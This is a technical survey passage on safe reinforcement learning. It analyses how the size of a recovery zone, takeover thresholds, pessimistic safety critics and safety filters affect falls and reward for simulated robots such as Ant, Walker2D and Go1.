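The rewards in the fixed-radius table belong to the composite policy. A designer who wants to remove the recovery policy after training needs to know what the task policy would earn without it, and *SafeExplorer* derives a bound on the difference. Let J be the task policy's expected return (its total discounted reward) when it acts alone, and J_mix the composite policy's return. Let r_max be the largest possible size of the reward in one step, and γ the discount on future reward, which is 0.99 here and has nothing to do with a critic's risk discount. Finally, let β be the share of time, with later steps counting less, that the task policy would spend in the recovery zone if nothing took over. Then

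|J − J_mix| ≤ 2 · r_max · β / (1 − γ)²

The two policies act identically outside the recovery zone, so any difference in return comes from steps inside it. The discounted return always lies between −r_max / (1 − γ) and r_max / (1 − γ), so one different action can change the return that follows by at most 2r_max / (1 − γ). Summing over the steps the task policy spends in the zone multiplies this bound by β / (1 − γ).

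The bound is informative only if β is below 1 − γ, or 1%, because any two returns differ by at most 2 · r_max / (1 − γ). The researchers also show that β is at most η / (1 − γ), where η is the highest chance that the task policy leaves the safe region on any one step. This guarantees a β below 1% only if η is below 1 in 10,000.

If the agent often enters the recovery zone, a high reward during training therefore doesn't guarantee that the task policy would earn a high reward alone, because the recovery policy may be responsible for much of it. However, the bound doesn't imply a large difference between the rewards with and without the recovery policy. If most takeovers are false alarms, the task policy might earn just as much without them, or more.

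The researchers measured the difference by switching the recovery policy off. At the end of training with a growing radius, it was 0 ± 16 on HalfCheetah and −6 ± 30 on Ant, where the recovery policy had stopped taking over. On Go1, where the recovery policy still controlled 4.8% of steps, the composite policy earned 584 ± 222 more, about 11% of its return. The task policy alone spent about 3.2% of its time in Go1's recovery zone, and the bound on the difference for that much time is 6,400. The HalfCheetah result can't be used to test the bound, because by the end of training the recovery zone contained only fallen robots. Walker2D depended much more on recovery. At the setting with the fewest falls, the recovery policy controlled 27% of steps late in training, and switching it off cut reward from 636 to 260.

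The bound also covers only reward. With the recovery policy switched off, Ant earned as much as before but fell in about 12% of episodes, and Go1 fell in 39%.

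## Widening the zone on purpose: threshold tests and pessimistic critics

When a learned critic replaces *SafeExplorer*'s hand-set boundary, the designer has to allow for the critic's errors, usually by making the recovery zone larger than an accurate critic would need. The designer can either move the threshold or train the critic to overestimate risk. Most errors then cause false alarms instead of missed alarms.

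Suppose a critic uses the discount of 0.8 and the risk threshold of 0.3 from the first section, and each estimate can be wrong by up to 0.1. If a collision is certain, the recovery policy takes over between four and seven steps before it. A policy that needs five steps will sometimes take over too late. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 changes the range to between five and ten steps, so the policy always takes over in time but may do so twice as early as necessary. This works only if the designer knows how large the errors can be, and they may be much larger in unfamiliar scenes than in testing.

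### Early aborts in Leave No Trace

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) measured this trade-off three years before Recovery RL. It trains a task policy alongside a reset policy, which learns to return the robot to its starting position so that nobody has to do it by hand. Before executing a proposed action, the agent checks the reset policy's value for that action, which is the discounted reward the reset policy would collect from then on. If the value is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over at once (an "early abort"). Unlike in Recovery RL, high values mean safety, so raising the threshold enlarges the recovery zone.

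Sometimes the reset policy can't bring the robot back, for example because the robot has run off a cliff. Outside a simulator, a person would then have to step in. The researchers count these *hard resets*, which correspond to violations.

In a small gridworld where some squares trap the agent, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78%, with little or no increase in the steps needed to solve the task. The researchers also tried three thresholds on simulated robots. An arm that pushed a puck could knock it out of reach. With the threshold raised to 80, it earned nearly the same reward with 33% fewer hard resets. For a robot running along a cliff, a threshold of 10 was enough to avoid 69% of the hard resets of an agent trained without a reset policy. (The paper has "early aborts" here, but such an agent has none, so it presumably means hard resets.)

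The robots' thresholds are on a scale from 0 to 100. If the reset policy earned nothing until the robot was back at the start and 1 per step afterwards, its value k steps from the start would be 100 · 0.99^k. A threshold of 80 would then trigger takeover when the robot was more than 22 steps from the start, and a threshold of 10 when it was more than 229 steps away. The actual rewards rise more gradually, but a harmless state can still fall inside the zone just because it is far from the start.

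A large zone may hurt task performance more than reported. Eysenbach and colleagues ran five seeds per setting on the robots and took the median over the seeds that solved the task. In most experiments every seed solved it, but where some failed, the median excludes the runs in which a large zone would have hurt performance most.

This damage appears in the gridworld, where the agent has five critics and the designer chooses how many must fall below the threshold to trigger takeover. A pessimistic rule requires only one, so the recovery zone is the union of all five critics' zones, while an optimistic rule requires all five. Only the optimistic agent explored efficiently. With the pessimistic rule, or one that used the average, the agent failed to solve the task at higher thresholds, probably because the reset policy has to practise returning from new places and the task policy was never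 allowed to reach them. On the simulated robots, the choice of rule made little difference.

### Why a threshold of zero isn't enough

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, designed a reward for which the theoretically correct threshold is exactly zero. Their safety policy earns between 0 and 1 per step, and more the farther it stays from the unsafe region. If it enters that region at step t, it pays a penalty of

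1 / (γ^t · (1 − γ))

Dividing the penalty by γ^t cancels the discount, so a distant failure reduces the return as much as an immediate one. Suppose an episode starts in a state from which failure after N steps is unavoidable. The rewards before the failure add up to at most (1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ), and the discounted penalty is 1/(1 − γ), so the total is at most −γ^N/(1 − γ), which is negative. From a recoverable state, the best policy avoids the penalty and collects only positive rewards. The sign of the optimal value therefore separates recoverable states from unrecoverable ones. The filter executes the task policy's action if that action's value is above the threshold and otherwise takes the action with the highest value.

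This guarantee holds only for the optimal value function, which a network can only approximate. The optimal value can also change abruptly at the boundary. For example, with a discount of 0.99, a cart that can just stop before a wall and then back away may have a value well above zero. If it were slightly faster and bound to crash in five steps, its value would be at most −95. A network that fits a smooth curve through this drop can place the zero crossing on either side of the true boundary. If it places the crossing too close to the wall, a threshold of zero lets the task policy drive the cart into states where a crash is unavoidable.

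Raising the threshold moves the boundary away from danger because values generally increase with distance from the unsafe region. But a threshold above zero sets how far from danger the safety policy must be able to stay on average, rather than separating recoverable states from unrecoverable ones. It therefore excludes safe states near an edge.

On the simplest test, a mass sliding along a line, the learned safe region at a threshold of zero already lay entirely inside the true one, so the threshold didn't need raising. In the next test, a simulated car moving at 1.2 m/s had to stay within 2 m of the centre along each axis, avoid a disc of radius 1 m in the middle, and reach a goal centred only 0.2 m from two of the edges. The researchers searched over thresholds and chose 67.38. With that setting, every test episode was safe and the average return over 10 runs was 7.08, compared with 2.84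 for the best of the other methods with no violations.

Without the filter, the task policy earned 46.38, about 39 more than with it, but only 1.7% of episodes were safe. That difference doesn't measure the return lost to false alarms, because the shortest route to the goal crosses the forbidden disc and a safe policy can't use it. Sue and colleagues' plot of a threshold sweep for the same car is better evidence, since safety rose and return fell as the threshold increased.

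The researchers also tested a physical silicone limb that bends when an electric current heats metal coils inside it. The filter had to keep the limb within 30 degrees of vertical, but it learned in a simulator whose typical error was about 15 degrees, half the permitted tilt. On the real limb, the filter worked only with a threshold of 90, which the researchers call very conservative. If they used a discount of 0.99, a common choice, the highest possible value was 100, so the filter approved only actions rated at 90% of the maximum or more. A designer can find out that a threshold is too low by watching the filter fail on a soft limb, but such failures would be unacceptable in a car.

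### Giving the fallback policy every step

The largest possible zone leaves the task policy with no control. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) includes this extreme in a threshold sweep. Its method, CALF-Wrapper, combines a trained task policy with a fallback policy that is known to reach a goal region and stay there. The method guarantees reaching the goal but does nothing to prevent violations on the way. The sweep therefore measures only how much task performance drops when the fallback policy gets more control.

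The wrapper uses the task policy's own critic, which estimates future reward instead of danger. It stores a reference value, initially the critic's estimate at the start of the episode. When the current estimate exceeds the reference by at least a threshold ν, the task policy acts and the reference rises to the current estimate. Otherwise the fallback policy acts. If the critic's estimate starts at v₀ and can't exceed M, the task policy can act at most (M − v₀)/ν times. After that, the fallback policy keeps control and completes the task. Raising ν gives the fallback policy more steps, and with an infinite ν it acts at every step.

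Malaniya and colleagues varied ν from one sixteenth of its default to 1,024 times the default, and also tested an infinite setting. They ran 100 trials per setting in each of four simulated environments. A pendulum had to balance upright, a cart had to swing up a pole and balance it, an underwater vehicle had to reach an opening at the surface while avoiding a costly area, and a mobile robot could collect a moving treasure on its way to a goal. Every trial ended in the goal region. The table compares returns at the two settings, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column shows the share of steps taken under the fallback policy at the default.

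| Environment | Infinite threshold | Default threshold | Fallback share at default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373 ± 53 | −215 ± 23 | 88.3% |
| Cart and pole | −763 ± 128 | −665 ± 113 | 89.5% |
| Underwater vehicle | −660 ± 16 | −560 ± 33 | 87.9% |
| Treasure robot | −30 ± 8 | 23 ± 6 | 69.8% |

Removing the task policy lowered the average return in all four environments, although the intervals for the cart and pole overlap. As the threshold rose, returns for the underwater vehicle and the treasure robot stayed close to their best until it reached about 16 times its default, then dropped sharply. The pendulum's return improved slightly up to about 256 times the default. The cart's return fluctuated irregularly but tended downward.

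At the default threshold, the fallback policy already controlled most steps, so its share of steps is a poor measure of how much performance is lost. Which steps the task policy keeps matters more. In another mode, the wrapper also lets the task policy act at random times, mostly near the start of an episode. For the cart and pole, this lowered the fallback share only from 89.5% to 84.8% but raised the return from −665 to −481.

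The results above come from well-trained task policies. When the researchers gave the underwater vehicle a poorly trained one, the return at the default threshold was −1,148, far below the −660 that the fallback policy earned alone. The largest zone was the better choice with a task policy this weak, which fits the success of *SafeExplorer*'s schedule, which starts with a large zone and shrinks it.

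### Training the critic to overestimate risk

Moving a threshold makes the agent more cautious about every action. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, instead raise the estimated risk mainly for actions that the data cover poorly. Their training loss is

α · (E_data[Q] − E_policy[Q]) + ½ · E_data[(Q − y)²]

Q is the estimated probability of failure and y is the usual Bellman target. E_data averages over recorded states and actions, and E_policy averages over the same states with actions drawn from the current policy. Minimising the loss raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers the estimated risk of actions in the data. The weight α sets the strength of this effect.

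For a critic that stores a separate number for each state and action, setting the derivative to zero with y held fixed gives

Q(s, a) = y + α · (π(a|s) / d(a|s) − 1)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses the action and d(a|s) is its share of the recorded actions in that state. Suppose α is 0.1, and a cart accelerated in 20% of the recorded cases and braked in 80%. If the current policy accelerates 60% of the time, the estimated risk of accelerating rises by 0.2 and that of braking falls by 0.05. Averaged over the policy's choices, risk is overestimated by 0.1. The critic is therefore pessimistic on average but can underestimate the risk of actions that the policy has come to avoid.

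Like SQRL, the method has no recovery policy. It replaces a rejected action with whichever of up to 100 draws from its own policy has the lowest estimated risk. The threshold is (1 − γ) times the difference between the permitted failure probability χ and the failure rate in the previous round of training, so more failures in one round make the threshold stricter in the next.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues derive an upper limit on the failure probability after each policy update. With high probability, it is at most

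χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · m/(1 − γ)²

Here, ζ is the error from estimating the failure rate with a finite sample, Δ is the critic's average overestimate, δ caps how much the policy can change in one update, and m is the largest average change in risk that the new policy causes in any state. A larger overestimate lowers the limit, and a large enough one brings it below χ.

The required overestimate can be impossible to reach. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and the paper's worst-case value of 2 for m, Δ would have to be about 28, but the researchers cap the critic's values at 1. The guarantee could still hold with much smaller policy updates or a smaller m, but it can't explain why the method works at settings like these.

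A second theorem covers learning speed. The gap between the current return and the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T updates, with or without the safety constraint, but the constraint adds a term that grows as χ gets smaller. The theorem predicts the direction of this effect better than its size, because changing χ can alter the relevant factor by at most 1, while the rest of that factor can be as large as 5,600 at the settings above.

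The researchers varied the limit χ on simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, with four seeds each. Stricter limits reduced failures in every environment but also slowed the growth in reward. At the standard setting of χ = 0.03, the method had fewer failures than the alternatives, with comparable or better task performance. One alternative, a variant of Leave No Trace with an ensemble of critics, also approached zero failures but took longer.

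Quite a few failures remained even at χ = 0. At that setting the threshold is zero or negative, so the agent rejects practically every action with any estimated risk and always takes the candidate that looks safest. Making the zone larger could not have prevented these failures. The researchers attribute them to the critic's errors early in training, when the action with the lowest estimated risk may not be the safest. The agent also has to experience some failures before the critic can learn what causes them.

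### When filtering costs nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* challenges the assumption that safety must cost performance. Its main theorem concerns a *perfect* filter. The filter works within the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever with certainty. In each of these states, an action counts as safe if every possible next state is also in the set. A perfect filter must meet two conditions:

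1. It replaces every unsafe action with a safe one.
2. It passes every safe action unchanged.

The theorem also assumes that the set isn't empty, that every training episode starts inside it, that rewards are bounded, that the environment, rewards and filter don't change over time, and that some technical measurability conditions hold. Under these assumptions, the agent never fails during training. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place, provided its usual requirements, such as sufficient exploration, still hold. If the task policy's return is within some margin of the best possible in the filtered environment, then running that policy through the same filter gives a return within the same margin of the best any safe policy could achieve.

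The proof compares two ways of choosing the best action. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter executes when the task policy proposes a, and let V be the value of the next state s′. Then

max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E[V(s′)] } = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

The two sides are equal because the filter's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. The filter passes any safe action the task policy proposes and replaces any unsafe one with a safe action. Both sides therefore lead to the same optimal value in every state.

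A recovery zone that is too large breaks condition 2. The filter then replaces some safe actions as well as unsafe ones, so the left-hand maximum covers fewer options and can be lower. If condition 1 still holds, the agent stays safe, but more training can't make up the loss. For the cart in the first section, whose zone began 2 m from the wall, no task policy could reach a mark at 1 m. A zone that is too small breaks condition 1, and a learned critic can break both conditions in different places. If the critic keeps learning alongside the task policy, as in Recovery RL, the filter also changes over time.

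Breaking condition 2 doesn't reduce the return if the filter blocks only safe actions that the best safe policy would never use. More generally, if the best action still available in every state is worse than the best safe action by at most κ in long-run return, the total loss is at most κ/(1 − γ). At a discount of 0.99 this bound is 100κ, so small losses can add up if the agent meets false alarms at every step. Returns in some of the threshold tests barely moved at first and then dropped sharply, possibly because the growing zone blocked only dispensable actions until it reached one that the task needed.

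The theorem is compatible with the performance losses measured in the threshold tests, because those tests violate condition 2 by design. It also covers only the return after training converges, and its benchmark is the best safe policy, so an unfiltered agent that takes dangerous shortcuts can still earn more.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* tests the idea with a simulated car on two tasks. In Goal, the car drives to a target between pillars, and in Circle, it follows a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. One filter simulates the fallback policy for up to 100 steps and lets the task policy act only if the car can stop safely. It had no violations in five runs per task, and its returns matched or exceeded those of an agent without a filter. Another filter, which relied on a learned value function alone, allowed some violations, but fewer than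 either of the two methods without a filter. Its return matched the simulation-based filter's on Goal but was clearly lower on Circle.

With an exact value function, the learned filter's threshold would be zero. The researchers instead ran a sweep and chose 0.4 for Goal and 0.1 for Circle, aiming for high returns and few violations. The values are roughly distances in metres, so the filter required about 40 cm of extra clearance on Goal. The Goal result shows that a carefully tuned margin can cause almost no loss of performance, but finding it took the same kind of threshold search that Sue and colleagues needed. The safety policy behind both filters had also trained for 2 million steps beforehand. The reported violation counts cover only the task policy's training, which lasted 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

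## Ant and Walker2D: when the recovery policy causes the falls

A learned recovery policy can fail, so letting it take over can cause accidents as well as prevent them. The clearest evidence comes from Ant and Walker2D, two of the simulated robots in *SafeExplorer*.

### How often recovery fails on Ant

Daneshmand and colleagues tested each fixed recovery policy separately. In one training run per robot, they logged every state in which the recovery policy took over. They restarted the policy from each of those states in the simulator and counted how often it finished without a fall. They ran this test for their full method and for a version in which the task policy doesn't imitate successful recoveries.

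| Robot | Takeovers, full method | Survived | Takeovers, no imitation | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 80,546 | 99.8% | 338,671 | 100.0% |
| Ant | 16,366 | 91.3% | 35,150 | 70.4% |
| Go1 | 94,212 | 97.0% | 255,881 | 97.4% |

With the full method, 8.7% of takeovers on Ant ended in a fall, over 40 times the rate on HalfCheetah. Without imitation, the rate on Ant was 29.6%, although the recovery policy was the same. The failure rate therefore depends both on how good the recovery policy is and on which states the task policy leaves it to recover from. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

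The researchers blame the reward they used to train Ant's recovery policy. It penalises large control signals, but keeping Ant upright takes strong corrections. They haven't tested this explanation. The recovery policy was also trained only from face-up positions, while a task policy that is still learning can flip the robot over. The recovery policy's interventions on Ant lasted 159 steps on average, or about 8 seconds of simulated time, compared with 5 steps on HalfCheetah.

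### More falls than with no recovery policy

Daneshmand and colleagues also reimplemented two earlier recovery methods, Recovery RL and the method from *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022), which adds a penalty whenever the recovery policy has to act. Both used the same frozen recovery policies and growing safe region as the full method. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of total falls during training over ten runs.

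| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no recovery policy | 3,899 ± 1,573 | 37,600 ± 11,202 | 17,458 ± 1,950 |
| Recovery RL, reimplemented | 1,298 ± 2,492 | 51,987 ± 7,168 | 1,753 ± 807 |
| Legged-locomotion method, reimplemented | 1,135 ± 987 | 55,202 ± 9,929 | 5,410 ± 1,228 |
| *SafeExplorer* | 15 ± 15 | 866 ± 718 | 830 ± 216 |

On HalfCheetah and Go1, where recovery usually works, the two earlier methods cut falls by two thirds to nine tenths. On Ant, both had more falls than PPO, which has no recovery policy. Recovery RL had about 14,400 more falls than PPO, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5,000 to 23,000, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

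One proposed explanation for the falls is a feedback cycle. The task policy drives Ant into a dangerous state and the recovery policy takes over, but it often fails and the episode ends. The task policy learns little from this about avoiding such states, so it soon returns to them. A reliable recovery policy hides the problem because most of these visits end safely.

Their catalogue of failures describes something similar in the version without imitation. Ant learned to balance briefly, but the recovery policy stayed in control for nearly every step of training. With imitation, the recovery policy's share of control dropped to almost nothing around update 1,000, after which reward climbed and falls levelled off. (The main Ant runs have only about 977 updates, so this description presumably comes from a longer run.)

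The cycle is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. PPO also failed to learn the task on Ant, earning a reward of 259, compared with 76 and 70 for the two earlier methods and 2,698 for the full method. So an agent can fail to learn to avoid danger even when it isn't trained with a weak recovery policy. The researchers also don't report how often recovery failed in the two reimplementations.

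### What the reimplementations leave out

The Recovery RL figure is weak evidence about the original method, because the reimplementation has no safety critic and instead triggers takeover at a hand-set distance from the upright posture. It also replaces the original's off-policy learning, which can reuse data from any policy, with PPO, which is on-policy and needs data from the policy it is updating. The reimplementation of the legged-locomotion method also omits the original switching rule, which relies on a model of the robot.

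The remaining part of Recovery RL is its way of recording takeovers, which credits the task policy's proposed action with the recovery action's result. This suits Recovery RL's original learning method, but PPO updates the policy based on whether the proposed action led to a better result than expected. The robot never carried out that action, so it can't have affected the result. At best these steps add noise to the update, and *SafeExplorer* argues that they bias it.

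Late takeover probably also caused some of the 52,000 falls at the standard radius. By the end of training, the recovery policy takes over only when Ant's body is about 4 cm above the height that counts as a fall. Halving the maximum radius increases this margin to about 24 cm. With that change, the reimplemented Recovery RL fell 15,628 times, less than half as often as PPO, though its reward was still only 103. A larger recovery zone therefore reduced falls on Ant even with this weak recovery policy.

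### The break-even condition

Suppose the recovery policy takes over n times. Let p_rec be the share of those takeovers that end in a violation, and p_task the share that would have ended in one if the task policy had stayed in control in the same states. The expected change in violations is

n · (p_rec − p_task)

Takeover reduces violations only if p_rec is smaller than p_task. A recovery policy that rarely fails can still do harm if it takes over in states where the task policy would have failed even more rarely.

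If the recovery policy took over 1,000 times in states where the task policy would have fallen 3% of the time, Ant's failure rate of 8.7% would mean 87 falls instead of 30. The 3% is an assumption, since Daneshmand and colleagues didn't measure how the task policy would have fared from Ant's takeover states. But an oversized zone can raise violations in this way, as well as waste time, because it adds harmless states where p_task is low and each takeover still carries the recovery policy's own risk.

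The example holds the recovery policy's failure rate, p_rec, fixed, which is often unrealistic. States farther from danger are usually easier to recover from, so p_rec tends to drop as the zone grows. In the fixed-radius runs, it evidently dropped fast enough to offset the larger zone on Ant, where the largest zone had the fewest falls, but perhaps not on Go1, where the largest zone had the most.

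Switching to the recovery policy can itself contribute to falls. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, 9.5% of training trajectories ended in a fall when the robot was learning to pace, compared with 2.5% when it was learning a narrow "catwalk" gait. The paper attributes this partly to the recovery policy's different gait, which made the robot wiggle during the switch. But pacing also leaves the robot standing on only two legs, and stricter triggers still reduced falls overall.

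### Walker2D: why rescues can add up to more falls

On Walker2D, the researchers varied the recovery policy while keeping the trigger fixed. To measure each policy's *catch rate*, they first let a walker move without any recovery policy, saved 200 states in which it crossed the takeover threshold, and counted how often the recovery policy could bring it back to the safe region from those states. In 88 to 97% of such states, the walker fell within about 20 steps if no recovery policy took over. They then trained task policies with each recovery policy, using the scaled distance and the largest recovery zone, with ten runs per row.

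| Recovery policy | Falls during training | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 37,954 ± 5,182 | 848 ± 192 |
| 97% catch rate | 9,634 ± 2,647 | 636 ± 117 |
| 72% catch rate | 120,080 ± 12,731 | 29 ± 20 |
| 58% catch rate | 115,608 ± 62,204 | 30 ± 17 |

The two weaker recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as using none. Yet the one with a 72% catch rate easily passes the break-even test, because it failed in 28% of states where the uncontrolled walker fell about 90% of the time.

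The test compares outcomes for a fixed set of takeovers, but the recovery policy also changes how many there are. A rescued walker goes back to the task policy that got it into trouble, and may need rescuing again moments later. Over a whole training run, recovery reduces violations only if

N_rec · p_rec < N_alone · p_alone

N_rec is the number of takeovers, N_alone is the number of times the agent would have entered those dangerous states if it had trained without a recovery policy, and p_alone is the share of those entries that would have ended in a violation. (The formula ignores violations that happen without a takeover.)

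The catch rates allow a rough estimate of N_rec. If every fall happened under the recovery policy, and the policy failed as often in training as in the test, 120,080 falls at a failure rate of 28% imply about 429,000 takeovers, or one every 19 steps. At that failure rate, only about 136,000 takeovers would have produced as many falls as PPO's 37,954. The same calculation for the best recovery policy gives about 321,000 takeovers, which is also far more than PPO's falls, but that policy failed in only 3% of its takeovers.

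The near-zero rewards suggest that the weak recovery policies took over so often because the task policy never learned to walk. This fits the feedback cycle better than the Ant results do, since PPO learned considerably more on Walker2D without a recovery policy. The trigger cannot be the only cause, because the best recovery policy used the same trigger and cut falls to a quarter of PPO's.

Walker2D also provides direct evidence that a larger zone can increase violations. With the 58% policy and the earlier, unscaled distance, shrinking the maximum radius from 8 to 4, then 2, then 1 enlarged the recovery zone and raised the average number of falls from 41,037 to 44,755, then 45,007, then 54,864. Only the last two are clearly above PPO's total. With the 97% policy and the scaled distance, enlarging the zone reduced falls. The best zone size therefore depends on the quality of the recovery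 policy.

### Recovery policies that exploit the critic's errors

The recovery policies for Ant and Walker2D learned from a reward for standing upright, so errors in a safety critic can't explain their failures. A recovery policy that learns by minimising a critic's estimate of risk, as in Recovery RL, can also fail by choosing actions because the critic wrongly rates them as safe.

Suppose the critic estimates the risk of each action with a random error e that is zero on average. Then

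E[min over a of (Q(s, a) + e_a)] ≤ min over a of Q(s, a)

where Q here is the true risk. The lowest estimate tends to belong to an action with a favourable error. If ten actions all have a true risk of 0.3 and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest estimate averages about 0.15. The bias grows with the number of options, so a planner like Recovery RL's, which compares many action sequences, is especially exposed, although similar sequences will have similar errors. The policy does real harm when the true risks differ. If braking has a true and estimated risk of 0.1, while an unfamiliar swerve has a true risk of 0.6 but an estimate of 0.05, the policy swerves.

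Experiments have measured this bias in related methods. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding et al., 2025) studied two algorithms that train a single policy to keep its expected cost below a limit. When cost exceeds the limit, the policy learns to reduce the critic's cost estimate, much as a recovery policy does. In several environments, the critics' estimates were consistently lower than the average cost over 1,000 episodes. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found severe underestimation in another single-policy method, which also satisfied its constraints poorly.

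Both papers deliberately make their cost estimates more pessimistic. Gao and colleagues store unsafe states in a memory and add an extra cost to states that resemble them, which reduced violations in their experiments. The other paper replaces the cost estimate with an upper confidence bound. A recovery policy probably has the same bias, since it minimises estimated risk all the time, not just when a limit is exceeded, but neither study tested one.

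Evidence from methods with two policies is less direct. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of deciding when to take over, and the worst used the critic of a recovery policy trained directly to minimise cost. The policy may have exploited errors in the critic, but an accurate critic could also explain the result, because it would delay takeover until almost the last safe moment.

The problem can also arise inside a world model, as in the car example from Seo and colleagues. Their recovery policy chooses the action with the highest predicted safety value, so if the model falsely predicts that driving into the obstacle makes the car jump to safety, the policy can learn to do that. Their results show that such a model produces worse filters, but they don't distinguish failures caused by bad recovery actions from failures to detect danger.

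One direct test is to record the critic's estimate for each action the recovery policy takes and compare it with how often a violation follows. If the estimates are accurate for randomly chosen actions but too low for the recovery policy's choices, the policy is exploiting the critic's errors.

One way to limit the problem is to keep the recovery policy close to actions in its data, as *SEVI* does by training it partly to copy human corrections. But Zhang and colleagues point out that this can fail when every known action in a state is dangerous, because trying an unknown one may be the only way to avoid an accident. They therefore keep unfamiliar actions out of the critic's training targets but let the recovery policy try them when all the known ones look unsafe.

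### Imitating only successful recoveries

Daneshmand and colleagues tried to break the feedback cycle by having the task policy learn from the recovery policy. Their method adds a term to the training loss:

−(λ/N) · Σ σ · ln π(a_rec | s)

The sum runs over the N steps in a batch when the recovery policy was in control. π(a_rec | s) is the probability density that the task policy gives to the recovery action, and λ sets the strength of imitation. The factor σ, called the outcome gate, is 1 if the robot returned to the safe region and 0 if it fell, so the task policy doesn't copy failed recoveries.

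On Ant, gated imitation made most of the difference. The version without imitation averaged 30,321 falls and a reward of 460 over ten runs. In the same batch, a version that had gated imitation but lacked the method's formula for the value of states in the recovery zone had 662 falls and a reward of 2,866. The replays suggest two reasons for the improvement. With imitation, Ant needed fewer than half as many takeovers, and a larger share of them succeeded.

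The researchers credit the gate, but none of their experiments imitates every recovery, successful or not. The results therefore show that gated imitation works, but not how much the gate contributes. The researchers did test a "soft" gate, which weights each recovery by how much it improved the estimated value of the robot's state. Ant fell 11,745 times with the soft gate, compared with 866 times with the full method. But the soft gate also pushes the task policy away from actions in recoveries that went badly, so it isn't the same as imitating every recovery.

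The strength of imitation, λ, matters too. In a separate set of runs, Ant averaged between 168 and 531 falls with λ between 0.001 and 0.1. With λ at 1, the average rose to 7,738, with large differences between runs, and reward fell to about a third of its level at 0.001.

Imitation also can't teach the task policy a correction that the recovery policy never makes successfully. Ant didn't strictly need a recovery policy to limit its falls. With constrained policy optimization, a single-policy method, it fell 838 times, about as often as with the full method, although it earned less than half the reward.

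### Testing a recovery policy before using it

Based on the Walker2D results, the researchers recommended measuring a recovery policy's catch rate before starting task training. The test requires few resources, and it predicted which recovery policies would help, whereas the reward those policies had earned in their own training did not.

But three recovery policies on one robot are too few to establish the minimum catch rate needed. The 72% and 58% policies did about equally badly, so the threshold lies somewhere between 72% and 97%. If training involves the 321,000 to 429,000 takeovers estimated above, a recovery policy would have to fail in fewer than about 9 to 12% of them to beat PPO. That suggests a catch rate of around 90%, but the figure would change with the robot and how often the trigger fires. It also can't be compared with Ant's 91.3% survival rate, because the catch-rate test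 uses only states from which the robot would almost certainly fall, while the Ant replays include every takeover.

A high catch rate doesn't mean the trigger works either. The 97% policy passed the test at every takeover distance the researchers tried, but it barely reduced falls at the unscaled distance because most of them happened without a takeover.

A designer whose recovery policy fails the test has to train a better one, and that training also causes falls. Ant fell 17,723 times while its recovery policy was being trained, before task training began. Counting those falls against a single training run shrinks the full method's advantage over PPO on Ant from a factor of 43 to a factor of 2. Daneshmand and colleagues suggest training the recovery policy in simulation or in a controlled rig, where falls do less harm, and reusing it across many runs.

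## Rapid switching at the edge of the zone

In Walker2D, the rescued robots returned to the task policy that had endangered them and soon needed rescuing again. Something similar can happen even when the recovery policy never fails. The cart in the first section, for example, kept backing away from the wall and driving forward again. The task policy regains control in almost the same state as before, so it chooses the same action. This cycle, which engineers call chattering, keeps the agent safe but prevents progress, and it continues until the boundary or one of the policies changes.

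### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.1. Its goal is at 1.05 and there is a wall at 1.5, but the critic overestimates the danger, so the recovery zone begins at 1.0. The task policy moves the agent from 0.9 to 1.0, where the recovery policy takes over and moves it back to 0.9. This is outside the zone, so the task policy moves it forward again, and the agent alternates between the two positions indefinitely. If the zone began at 1.1, the agent's next step from 1.0 would carry it past the goal.

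Letting the recovery policy keep control for longer makes switching less frequent, but the agent still turns back at 1.0 every time and never reaches the goal. If the recovery policy keeps control until the agent reaches 0.7, the agent takes three steps back and three steps forward, so the cycle lasts 6 steps instead of 2. In general, if the zone begins at b, the recovery policy returns control at r, and each step has length δ, the cycle lasts 2(b − r)/δ steps. The recovery policy controls half of all steps in both the 2-step and 6-step cycles, so its share of control doesn't measure how often control switches.

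This remedy is a form of hysteresis, where switching on and switching off follow different conditions, as in a thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Hysteresis does not correct a misplaced boundary, but reducing the number of switches can still help because each takeover may carry some risk of its own. If that risk were 0.1%, 600 steps of the short cycle would include 300 takeovers and a 26% chance of at least one violation. Over the same 600 steps, the longer cycle would have 100 takeovers and a chance of about 10%.

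Hysteresis works best when noise causes the switching. *Hysteresis-Based RL* (de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) describes a vehicle whose learned policy steers left in one area and right in the next. Near the border, a small error in the measured position can make the vehicle steer the wrong way. A safety critic's errors can have the same effect. If the true risk is 0.29, the threshold is 0.3 and estimates vary by ±0.05, control passes back and forth at random. Hysteresis prevents this by handing control back only when the estimate falls below 0.2. With a risk discount of 0.8, the recovery policy would then keep control until an inevitable collision is eight steps away instead of six.

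The condition for handing back control can also be a waiting time. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) considers a learned controller that regains control from a risk-reducing one only after the risk has been acceptable for T seconds. The wait shrinks the learned controller's region and enlarges the other's, but together they still cover the same states. In the example, waiting two steps after leaving the zone also results in handing back at 0.7. Hysteresis therefore enlarges the recovery zone for an agent that has just been in it.

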